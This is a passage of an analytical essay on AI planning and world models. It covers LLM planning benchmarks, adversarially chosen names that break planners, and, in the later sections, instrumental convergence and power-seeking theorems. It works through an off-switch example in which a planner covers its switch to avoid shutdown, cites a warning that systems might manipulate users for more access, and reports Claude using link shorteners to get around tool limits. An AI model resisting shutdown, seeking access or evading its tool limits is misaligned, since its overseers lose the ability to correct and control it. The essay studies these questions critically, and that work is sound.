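The program samples sequences of motor commands. Some close the gripper around the top block and begin to lift it, and one swings the arm sideways through the tower. For that sequence, the model predicts blocks lying on the table, because in its training videos objects moved when hit and fell when they lost their support. The videos don't have to include these blocks, or any tower, as long as the network has learned enough from other collisions. If the features predicted for that sequence are closer to those of the goal picture than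 the features predicted for any other sequence, the robot swings its arm.

The model now represents toppling as an option, although nobody listed it. The state needs no predicate for "fallen", because a fallen block looks different from a stacked one. The model predicts the effect of the swing by generalising from past collisions, so no author has to declare it. The swing needs no entry of its own, because it is made of the same small motor commands as a careful lift. These are the three ways a learned model can offer more means of reaching a goal than a written list.

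The push test is the closest Zholus and colleagues came to testing this. It supports the general mechanism, because the program found a way to move an object by hitting it, but the motion of one object pushed across a table is much easier to predict than the collapse of a tower.

The learned version also lacks the written operator's conditions. That operator knocked off one block at a time and required an empty hand. The arm could knock down two blocks at once, or hit the tower with a block it was already holding.

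Planning with a learned world model also changes how side effects are penalized. Klassen and colleagues had to add a penalty for each fact that a plan changed unnecessarily. A goal picture does some of this automatically, because the distance to it covers everything in view. If a vase stands upright in the goal picture, a plan that knocks it over gets a worse score, even if nobody has written a predicate for "broken". A crack on the far side of a block doesn't affect the score, because it is out of view.

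### Language models and the names in a PDDL file

A language model can also plan from a written list, and tests of this help separate what is in the list from what the model adds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) gave several models the PDDL files for a task and asked for a plan. The models could not use a planner or any other tool. The study used 360 newly generated tasks, 45 in each of eight competition domains. Some were very large, with up to 477 blocks. A checking program accepted a plan only if every action was possible when its turn came and the goal held at the end.

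Then they replaced every name with a random string, so that "drive", "truck" and "at" became meaningless, and ran the tests again.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (the best classical planner tested) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

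When the tasks used ordinary names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the classical planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task, but not in every domain. In the Spanner domain, it solved all 45 tasks, while Scorpion Maidu, one of the classical planners, solved 30. In Rovers, it solved 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31. It also used far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds.

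Scrambling the names leaves every precondition and effect unchanged, so the classical planner, which treats "truck" only as a label, gets the same score. A language model has been trained on text about trucks and may favor plans that load several parcels before driving off, although this isn't in the schema. If the model does worse without the word, it was probably using such knowledge.

In these tests, the extra knowledge could only help a model choose among listed actions. The checking program would have rejected a plan in which the driver phoned a colleague, even if that was sensible, so the reachability proof applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro as it does to STRIPS. Such knowledge works like the rules of thumb that guide a classical search. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) had language models write such rules as programs, which a symbolic planner then used.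 It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved 148 of 180 tasks this way.

The drop is an imperfect measure of lost knowledge. Random strings may be harder to keep apart, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the scrambled tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words). Scrambling also leaves some familiar clues in place. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure, for example by noticing that pushing things around a grid resembles the puzzle game Sokoban. Recognising a domain seems to have helped less than one might expect, since the model's total fell by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it never recognised (from 141 to 134).

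### Partial scrambling and misleading names

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (October 2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 blocks-world tasks five times, with more of the names replaced each time. It solved 27 with the original names, 25 with a quarter of them replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. The model never declined to answer, and its failures came from malformed or impossible actions. With only 40 tasks, the rise from 15 to 16 means little, but the overall fall is large.

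A month later, in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models fail. They described the tasks in English instead of PDDL. The table gives success rates when a model had to produce the whole plan in one attempt.

| Model and task | Ordinary names | Random English words | Names chosen to mislead |
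|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, unlocking a door | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, blocks world | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, unlocking a door | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, blocks world | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Misleading names did more harm than random ones in all four rows, though only slightly in the last. This suggests that names don't help only by being familiar, and that the models bring in the ordinary meanings of words even when the task defines them differently. The misleading names came from a program rewarded for causing failures, so the results show how much harm such names can do, but not how often they would turn up by chance.

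When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names stood for, it often could, and it then planned well with its own translations. The definitions therefore contained enough information to recover the meanings, but the model had not used that information well when planning with the original names.

Both follow-ups tested models older than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 6% of its score when Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names. GPT-4.1 had lost its entire score and GPT-5 had lost 26%, so newer models seem to depend less on familiar names, at least when the replacements are random.

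Models may also improve more at some parts of planning than at others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 1,040 questions about planning tasks. Larger models, and models that reasoned step by step, were better at judging whether an action was possible and what it would change, but hardly any better at judging which facts were reachable or which were landmarks. Letting the models keep written notes of the states they had explored did not fix this. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger ones that rival classical planners. For the smaller models, it suggests that a model can predict one step well without having a good sense of what many steps together can achieve.

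## Which limits do learned world models keep?

A learned world model can predict what happens when a robot arm hits a tower of blocks without anyone writing an operator for that action. But people still choose the model's inputs, outputs and training data, and what the model learns from them can be wrong. The model can therefore still omit some ways of reaching a goal and include others that wouldn't work.

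### Outside the inputs and outputs

A network that learns chess from board positions and legal moves can never plan to bribe its opponent, however well it plays, because no arrangement of pieces represents a bribe. The board game Othello is a simpler case. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained networks on 20 million Othello games, each written as a list of the squares where the players placed their tiles. The 60 squares where a tile can be placed are the network's only possible inputs and outputs. It could list them in about 10<sup>82</sup> orders, but each order describes only tiles on a board. The induction that kept a STRIPS planner inside its reachable set also works here, because every step only adds another square.

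A language model has a much wider range of outputs, including a message offering somebody money. Its main limit is where its text can go. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that may be capable of communicating by email but can't do so until it has access to an email service.

The chess network cannot represent bribery as an option. A language model without email can represent writing to Ann's brother but cannot do it, though that option can become available while the system is running. *The Loss of Control Playbook* warns that a future system might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more access. The chess network could not do this, because it has no way to represent a request.

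### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its behaviour must contain a predictive model, even if nobody built one in. This is because an observer can work out roughly what each action leads to from the agent's choices alone. For such agents, the result contradicts Brooks's argument that a robot can behave intelligently without an internal model because the world is its own best model.

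The proof extracts the model by giving the agent a series of choices. Suppose a robot hand sometimes fumbles when it tries to pick up block A, and we want to know how often. We set a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

- Wave left, then try to pick up A 100 times and fumble at most 20 times.
- Wave right, then try to pick up A 100 times and fumble more than 20 times.

A competent agent starts with the wave assigned to the more likely result. If it waves right, we ask again with 21 instead of 20, then 22, and so on until it waves left. If it switches at 30, the hand fumbles about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

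The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Let n be the largest number of subgoals it can handle in a row, and let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.1 means it has at least 90% of the best agent's chance of success. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

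With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore act as if that event never happened and still meet the theorem's standard. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent that is imperfect or handles only a limited number of subgoals need not learn about rare events.

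Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method fails for agents that only have to get their next step right. They prove that such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices give no information about the probabilities.

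The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of states and a fixed set of actions. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that the probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. This last condition excludes the blocks world in which toppling cracks a block, because no action mends a cracked block. The fixed sets matter more for which means an agent can find. An agent that could achieve every goal in the original blocks world would have to know how its 22 states and 18 actions fit together, but it would not need to know that blocks can crack. The theorem guarantees a model of the states and actions that somebody has specified, but it does not establish how much of the real world they cover.

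*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of the state. Even if every state looks identical to the agent, it must know the probabilities to do as well as possible, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent can therefore achieve a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a robot that works from a picture of its goal need not learn about cracks that its camera can't see.

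### Enough of the board

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of its environment. Which aspects it captures depends partly on what its training rewarded. The Othello networks learned to predict the next move. Vafa and colleagues trained one of them further to reconstruct the whole board from the moves so far. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. They wrote that the network had recovered "enough of" the board to determine which moves were legal.

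That was all its original training required. But a player who wants to win needs to know who owns each tile, because two boards can allow the same moves while the player is far ahead on one and far behind on the other. Training can leave out a distinction like this for much the same reason that a PDDL author leaves out the predicate "cracked": the task doesn't seem to need it. The learned gap is harder to find because there is no list of predicates to check.

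Vafa and colleagues looked for such gaps with an *inductive bias probe*, a test of how a network generalises from very little new data. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that works from the board should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70. An identical transformer that had not been trained on Othello games scored 0.71. Training on the games raised the scores of four other types of network, but none scored above 0.69.

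This result is compatible with an earlier finding that researchers could read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. A network can contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns a new task.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also applied this probe to the motion of planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each described by the positions of its sun and planets at regular intervals. The model predicted the next positions almost perfectly, with an R<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

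They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. When it had seen 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>, where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), so it did not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

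The network arguably didn't need forces to predict undisturbed orbits. Kepler predicted orbits very accurately before Newton, and his method is enough for someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next month. But a planner needs a model that stays accurate when something interferes, for example to work out what a rocket engine would do to an orbit. The training data contained no case of anything pushing a planet off its course, and high accuracy on undisturbed orbits is no evidence that the network would stay accurate in such a case.

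Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 network by Lemos and colleagues that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, because its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. This approach needs someone who already knows what kind of structure to look for, much as a classical planner needs someone to write its operators.

### What planners learn from examples of plans

The choice of training examples also affects what a language model learns about a planning domain. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained copies of Gemma 2, a language model with nine billion parameters, on three kinds of plan:

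- **Efficient plans**, which came from the planner Fast Downward.
- **Random walks**, in which a program picked any possible action at each step and then treated wherever it ended up as the goal.
- **Random walks without returns**, which never went back to a state they had already visited.

The researchers trained the models on problems with three to five blocks. In one test, they stopped partway through a plan and checked whether the model gave every possible next action a higher probability than every impossible one. They also tested the models on larger problems.

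| Training plans | Ranked all possible actions above all impossible ones | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 99% | 53% | 0% |
| Efficient plans | 9% | 100% | 59% | 6% |

A simplified delivery domain gave a similar pattern for the ranking test, with 82%, 33% and 4%.

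The model that learned from efficient plans solved every small problem but gave the worst ranking of actions. Its training data contained only actions that led towards a goal, so it gave possible but unhelpful actions about as low a probability as impossible ones. A model may therefore give a very low probability to an unusual but possible move if no plan in its training data uses it. Training on random walks fixed this on small problems, but the resulting model reached no goals in problems with six or more blocks. Emami and colleagues suggest that random walks differ most from the plans that solve larger problems.

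The models' internal activity contained more information than their choices showed. From that activity alone, a simple classifier could tell possible actions from impossible ones almost perfectly, whichever plans the models were trained on. It was less consistent at identifying facts about the state. In a model trained on random walks, it could always tell whether the hand was empty, but was poor at telling which block was on which.

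These models are small by current standards, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored the best classical planner on competition tasks, is far more capable. Training data may still affect more capable models in the same way, since people mostly write down plans that worked.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, report a larger gap between language models and agents with an explicit model. They invented a game called FLUX, wrote its rules in ordinary English and turned the rules into a simulator. Agents trained in the simulator won about 79% of their games, while language models that worked from the text won about 11%. Some of the language models' failures happened because they lost track of the state or tried impossible actions. But the agents had both an exact record of the state and practice at the game, so the result doesn't show how much the explicit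 model contributed.

### Plans that work only in the model

A planner that searches a learned model can also find plans that would never work. Suppose a robot could move its arm in a million different ways, ten of which would put a book on a high shelf, and its model correctly predicts the outcome of 99.9% of these movements. The model will predict success for nearly all of the ten that work, but also for about 1,000 that don't. If the robot picks one of the movements predicted to succeed, it has only about a 1% chance of picking one that works.

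Even with a highly accurate model, the planner can go wrong because it picks the movements with the best predicted results, and those predictions are especially likely to contain errors in the plan's favour. More computing power can make this worse, because a longer search finds more of these errors. The NASA rover's planner made a similar mistake when its plan had the rover transmit data it had not yet collected. A person could find the missing precondition and add it, whereas a network's mistake is spread over millions of weights.

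In the hide-and-seek game, the seekers could ride on a box because the game's physics allowed it. If engineers had used the same simulator to plan for physical robots, a planner could have chosen box riding because it worked in the simulator, even though the robots couldn't have done it.

One remedy for bad predictions is to check the results often. After RoboJEPA starts to act, it takes a new picture and plans again, so a bad prediction may affect only a few movements. This works when the robot can retry a missed grasp, but not when a softbot has deleted a file because its model wrongly predicted that a copy existed.

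Another remedy is to stay close to the training data, where predictions are usually more reliable. The penalty that kept Dreamer 4 near recorded human play has this effect. Staying close removes many false options, but it also removes real ones that nobody has tried. Before a trial, a new method that works and an error in the model can look exactly alike, so a planner can't find new methods without some risk of acting on errors.

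### Unusual uses for ordinary objects

Language models have shown this weakness on everyday problems. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,683 problems, most of which call for using an object in an unusual way, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. About a fifth have no solution. GPT-4 wrote most of the problems, and people checked them.

On the solvable problems, GPT-4 proposed something physically impossible or otherwise unworkable 37.5% of the time, and an efficient solution 18.9% of the time. In a sample of 200 unworkable answers, 42.4% of the errors were attempts to use a tool in a way it could not be used, such as stapling tape onto broken glass. Other errors included putting a shoe box inside a DVD case and relying on tools that were not there. On a smaller set of problems, some of them unsolvable, a typical person was right 65.1% of the time on one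 attempt, while the language models were right between 35% and 42% of the time.

People did well in familiar settings such as the home, but GPT-4 outperformed them on gardening and fishing problems. For example, the people had no idea how to get rid of aphids without pesticide, while GPT-4 suggested soaking crushed garlic in water and adding it to a spray. Telling GPT-4 to check each step of its answer also cut the share of its solutions that were unworkable by 9.7 percentage points.

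Later models improved. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, a 2025 paper, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers about whether a saucepan could drive in a nail. GPT-4o gave consistent reasons why the pan's flat, heavy base would work and why a screwdriver would be a poor choice.

Qian, Ha and colleagues set a harder test, *CreativityBench*, in May 2026. They used language models to help build a database of about 4,000 objects, their parts, the properties of those parts and more than 150,000 possible uses, then turned it into 14,000 tasks. In one task, somebody has to open a sealed box and can use the tip of a key because it is rigid and sharp. Ten models could often choose a suitable object, but their performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part or property. Increasing model size soon stopped improving results, and Qwen3-32B, an open model, was better at finding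 new tools than models in the GPT-5 family.

The drop may exaggerate the problem. The researchers built each task backwards from a solution in their database, so a model that suggests a different part may lose marks even if its idea would work. Still, a plan's success often depends on using the right part. The round end of a key, for example, won't open the box. Telling models to reason step by step helped little. In a trial on 100 MacGyver problems, GPT-4.1-mini was told to list each tool's parts and properties first, and its average feasibility score rose only from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5.

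### Can a program find uses that nobody can list?

Better models might overcome all of these failures. But Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that no algorithm, however good its model, can discover new uses for objects as living things can, even if it controls a robot. If they are right, no program can escape a closed world by learning.

Two related papers, *Emergence of Organisms* and *The World Is Not a Theorem*, help to fill in the steps of the argument:

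1. An object such as a screwdriver has an indefinite number of uses, because different uses depend on different properties.
2. The uses have no natural order.
3. Nobody can deduce a new use from the old ones. An engine block can power a car, form the frame of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. That it makes a good paperweight does not imply that it will crack coconuts.
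4. So nobody can list all the uses in advance, and they therefore "cannot be treated algorithmically".

The last step is the weak point. A calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before, although no one could list all the possible sums, because it has a procedure for computing each answer when it is needed. A program that looks for uses could work the same way. Given an engine block, a coconut and the goal of opening the coconut, it would need a way to predict what happens when one hits the other.

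The third step doesn't prevent this. The block's weight, hardness and shape let us predict that it can crack a coconut, although we can't deduce this from its use as a paperweight. A learned model can make the same kind of prediction from other collisions. The seekers in the hide-and-seek game had no list of uses for boxes, but they found that a box could carry them, which the game's designers had not thought of.

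Listing descriptions of a screwdriver's uses is easier than telling which ones are true. A program could print every English text of up to 200 characters. The printout would include every use of a screwdriver that anyone can describe in that space, along with far more nonsense. Picking out the true descriptions takes knowledge of screwdrivers, paint tins and so on. A robot can do without descriptions. If it searches over small arm movements, some of those movements lever the lid off a tin, even if nothing in the program stands for "lever".

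The argument still holds in a more modest form, in that a planner can only discover uses that depend on properties its model includes. With a simulator of solid objects, it could discover that an engine block cracks coconuts, but not that garlic repels aphids, because the simulator contains no chemistry. Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov (2024), in *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models*, describe a robot that has to scoop beans from a jar into a cooker without a spoon. Its description of the world doesn't record that a glass can hold things, so it cannot solve the problem until it discovers this. They suggest that a language model could search its *embedding space*, the space of numbers in which it encodes concepts, for such ideas, but that the space's dimensions would still limit the search.

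This limit is real, but it is much looser than the one a list of predicates imposes. A network that encodes each concept with thousands of numbers can represent combinations that nobody has named. People also have limited senses and concepts, so this limit alone does not establish the distinction between living things and programs that Roli and colleagues set out to draw.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* also separates organisms from algorithms because living things have needs of their own. Jaeger (2023) returned to this point in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, arguing that organisms can set their own goals because they build and maintain themselves. A related claim is that algorithms do not act from a history of their own. In an online discussion, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, one commenter objected that a language model has plenty of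 history in its trained weights and in the text it is working on. That objection addresses memory but not self-maintenance.

A person can give a program a goal, even if only living things can have goals of their own. The program then has to find a way to achieve it, and it can search for a way to open a coconut without being hungry.

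## What does this history show about the means an advanced AI could choose?

A program that has to open a coconut can do so only if it stays switched on until the coconut is open, and the same is true of almost any other task. Several researchers have concluded from such observations that advanced AI systems could be dangerous whatever people ask them to do. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

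1. An AI system with a goal chooses among the options that its world model represents, and favours those that the model predicts will achieve the goal.
2. If the model covers enough of the real world, these options include staying on, gaining resources and preventing interference.
3. Such means are useful for a wide range of goals.
4. An advanced AI system is therefore likely to pursue them, even if nobody listed them or asked for them.

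The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the last two steps in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives Bostrom's list of such means: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Bostrom argued that even a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate possible threats, and that people might be both resources and threats.

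The computer scientist Stuart Russell is known for his example of a robot that disables its off switch because somebody has told it to fetch coffee. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes another of his examples, in which a superintelligent system has to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone alive tumours because testing treatments on them is the fastest way to find a cure.

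A classical planner fits the first premise by design. Whether its subgoals include staying switched on or gaining resources depends on what its author put in the model.

### Two kinds of chess

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* describes a "logical" version of chess in which the universe consists of the board and two players, and the rules of chess are the laws of physics. Real chess takes place in a room, where there are other ways to win. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, lists some of them. A player could annoy or drug the opponent, bribe the referees, move pieces while the opponent looks away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated.

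Logical chess and chess played in a room can have the same goal, such as a position in which the opponent's king is in checkmate. Only legal moves lead to that position in logical chess, but in a room a player can also reach it by picking up the pieces and rearranging them. A program that models only the board plays logical chess, so its record of legal play is not evidence of what it would do with a model of the room.

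Arbital's page claims that almost all real problems are like real chess, because most things affect most other things. In principle, even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon. But the page grants that nobody could use this pull, because no one could isolate an effect to control. An influence is a means only if the AI can direct it towards a goal, so the AI has fewer means available than there are physical connections.

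### An off switch in STRIPS

Suppose a robot has to fetch coffee from an office kitchen, and its planner looks for the shortest plan. The planner's description of the task lists four actions: walk to the kitchen, take a coffee, walk back to the office and hand over the coffee. The plan is those four steps. The description doesn't include whether the robot is on, so the planner cannot represent anything that might turn it off.

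If we add the fact *on* and make it a precondition of every action, the planner finds *on* among the conditions for every step as it works back from the goal. Being on is therefore an instrumental subgoal. But *on* is true at the start and no operator deletes it, so by the STRIPS assumption it stays true and the plan does not change.

If we next add an action that puts a cover over the off switch, the planner can guard the switch, but it doesn't, because the extra step doesn't help it reach its goal.

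The description still lacks an event that turns the robot off. Suppose a colleague in the kitchen will switch the robot off if it arrives with its switch uncovered. Classical planning leaves out such events because it assumes that only the planner acts. An author can still write the colleague's action as an effect of the robot's own by replacing "walk to the kitchen" with two operators. One requires the switch to be covered and only moves the robot. The other requires the switch to be uncovered, moves the robot and deletes *on*.

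When the planner works back from the coffee, it reaches a point where the robot must be in the kitchen and on. Entering with the switch uncovered would delete *on*, so *covered* becomes a subgoal, and the planner adds a first step to achieve it.

| What the description contains | Shortest plan |
|---|---|
| The four actions | Fetch the coffee, in four steps |
| The same, with *on* as a precondition of every action | The same four steps |
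| The same, with an action that covers the switch | The same four steps |
| The same, with the colleague's action | Cover the switch, then fetch the coffee |
| The colleague's action, but no way to cover the switch | None |

The goal and the search are the same in every row. If a classical planner leaves its off switch alone, the reason may just be that its author left one of the three pieces out of its model: a fact stating that the planner is on, an event that turns it off, or an action that prevents that event. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence that its goal is safe to give to a system with a wider model.

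Staying on isn't a goal in itself for the planner either. If the goal were to deliver the coffee and then be off, and the description had an action for switching off, the plan would end with that action. An author could also use a *dont-disturb* constraint, of the kind Weld and Etzioni proposed, to forbid covering the switch. In the fourth row, the planner would then find no plan and have to decline the request. As with the deleted files, somebody has to think of the switch before they can write the constraint.

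A learned model could contain all three pieces without anyone writing them down, if its training data showed people switching robots off and things that got in those people's way. It could also lack them, just as the network trained on undisturbed orbits never learned what a push would do. A language model probably has them, because people have written a lot about off switches, including this argument. Agents built on language models already use some means that their developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its model Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

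### Useful means and chosen means

A system can represent an option and never choose it. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe runs together three claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power, with catastrophic results.

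Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught. Anyone who argues that an agent would seek power because power is useful must therefore also show that the agent cares about little else, or cares far too weakly about other things.

Gallow's objection applies even to an agent with a single goal, because pursuing something useful takes time and effort. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop new technology first, because that would delay the delivery.

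The same calculation applies to the coffee robot. Suppose a delivered coffee is worth ten points, minus one for each step of the plan, and a coffee that never arrives is worth nothing. Covering the switch guarantees five points. Leaving it uncovered gives six points unless the colleague intervenes. If the colleague intervenes with probability p, the expected score is 6(1 − p), so covering the switch is better only if p is greater than 1/6. In an office where people rarely touch the switch, even a planner with a complete description of how off switches work would leave this one uncovered.

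Gallow goes on to ask what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random value, and the agent picks the act with the best expected result. If it picks one of n acts with a probability above 1/n, Gallow counts that act as a convergent means, in a weak sense. Three biases appear:

- The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance.
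- It tends to keep its present desires.
- It tends to choose acts that give it more choices later.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources, and concludes that the three biases give Bostrom's conclusion weak support at best.

Random desires may be a poor guide to the goals that AI systems will have, and Gallow assumes them only for the sake of argument. A random desire can as easily favour a world in which the robot is off as one in which it is on, but nearly all the tasks people give to robots require the robot to stay on until it has finished. This makes a bias towards staying on more likely than Gallow's result suggests, though only for the length of the task. It gives much less support to the idea that a robot would gather resources without limit, because tasks such as making coffee rarely require that.

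Other philosophers have questioned other parts of the thesis. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow accepts. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the claim may not help much in predicting what AI systems will do.

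### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a version of the thesis. Its model has finitely many states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of acting that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less.

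Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward an optimal agent could collect starting from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect an average reward of 1/2, while an agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Having more options gives the agent more power even when its goal is unspecified.

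If a robot must settle permanently in room A, room B or the state "off", and these have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, then "off" has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms, it would have the highest reward in one order out of every hundred. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if shutdown is a single state the agent can never leave, and the agent can reach enough other states, then most ways of assigning the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In their Pac-Man example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones that look nothing like the game's score.

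Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite models. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such policies would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that a real system's reward function is not arbitrary, because designers try to choose good rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later theorem by Turner and Tadepalli that covers a broader class of decision-makers, but also cites Turner's warning that trained systems do not necessarily optimise their reward.

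The result about shutdown also depends on how the model represents being off. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of states among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. These states might differ only in which sheep the machine is counting. With two rooms and ten dream states, the highest of the twelve rewards falls in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the same reasoning, most reward functions now favour going there, so a designer could make a machine harmless by giving it many such states to move among.

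Thorstad has some sympathy with the reply that a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, but points out that this reply undermines the original argument. If ten states can deserve the same treatment as one, then counting states is of little help in predicting what an agent will do. Likewise, in the three-block world, dividing the table into 100 squares turned one state into 970,200 without giving the robot hand any new ability. To defend the original argument, one would have to show that AI systems are likely to have goals that distinguish many situations in which the machine is running and few in which it is off. That is plausible for goals about the outside world, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

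The coffee example doesn't depend on such a count. The planner covers the switch because the robot must be on to deliver the coffee, however many states the description has. This reasoning is firmer than a claim about most goals, but it applies only to goals that require the robot to be on and models that represent that requirement.

Thorstad also doubts that facts about most possible goals tell us much about any particular agent. Suppose someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't show the person could easily have held those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options increases the number of possible sets of values that favour a crime, without making a crime any more likely. Similarly, judging what an AI system is likely to do requires knowing which goals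 its training tends to produce.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) calls a related difficulty the "wise fool" problem. The theorems' agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. Thorstad (2026) adds that existing language models do understand. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, GPT-4o refused and gave the right moral reasons.

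This reply answers the charge that an advanced system would take its instructions absurdly literally. It is weak evidence about behaviour, because Thorstad asked about an obvious atrocity in a conversation where the model had nothing to gain from it. An agent partway through a long task faces less obvious choices, and it has to notice them without anyone asking.

### Keeping the model or the task small

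If a planner cannot find means that its model leaves out, leaving dangerous means out of the model is one way to make an AI system safer. Arbital's page mentions this approach for *oracles*, systems that only answer questions. The page's most extreme example is an oracle that deals only with what can be proved from the axioms of set theory. For a more useful system, the main difficulty is being sure that its options are as narrow as they seem.

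In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made a broader proposal to divide work among many AI services, each with a bounded task, limited resources and limited time, instead of building one agent with open-ended goals. A service could plan delivery routes far better than any person even if its model contained only roads, traffic and parcels, and with such a model it could never plan to bribe a traffic officer.

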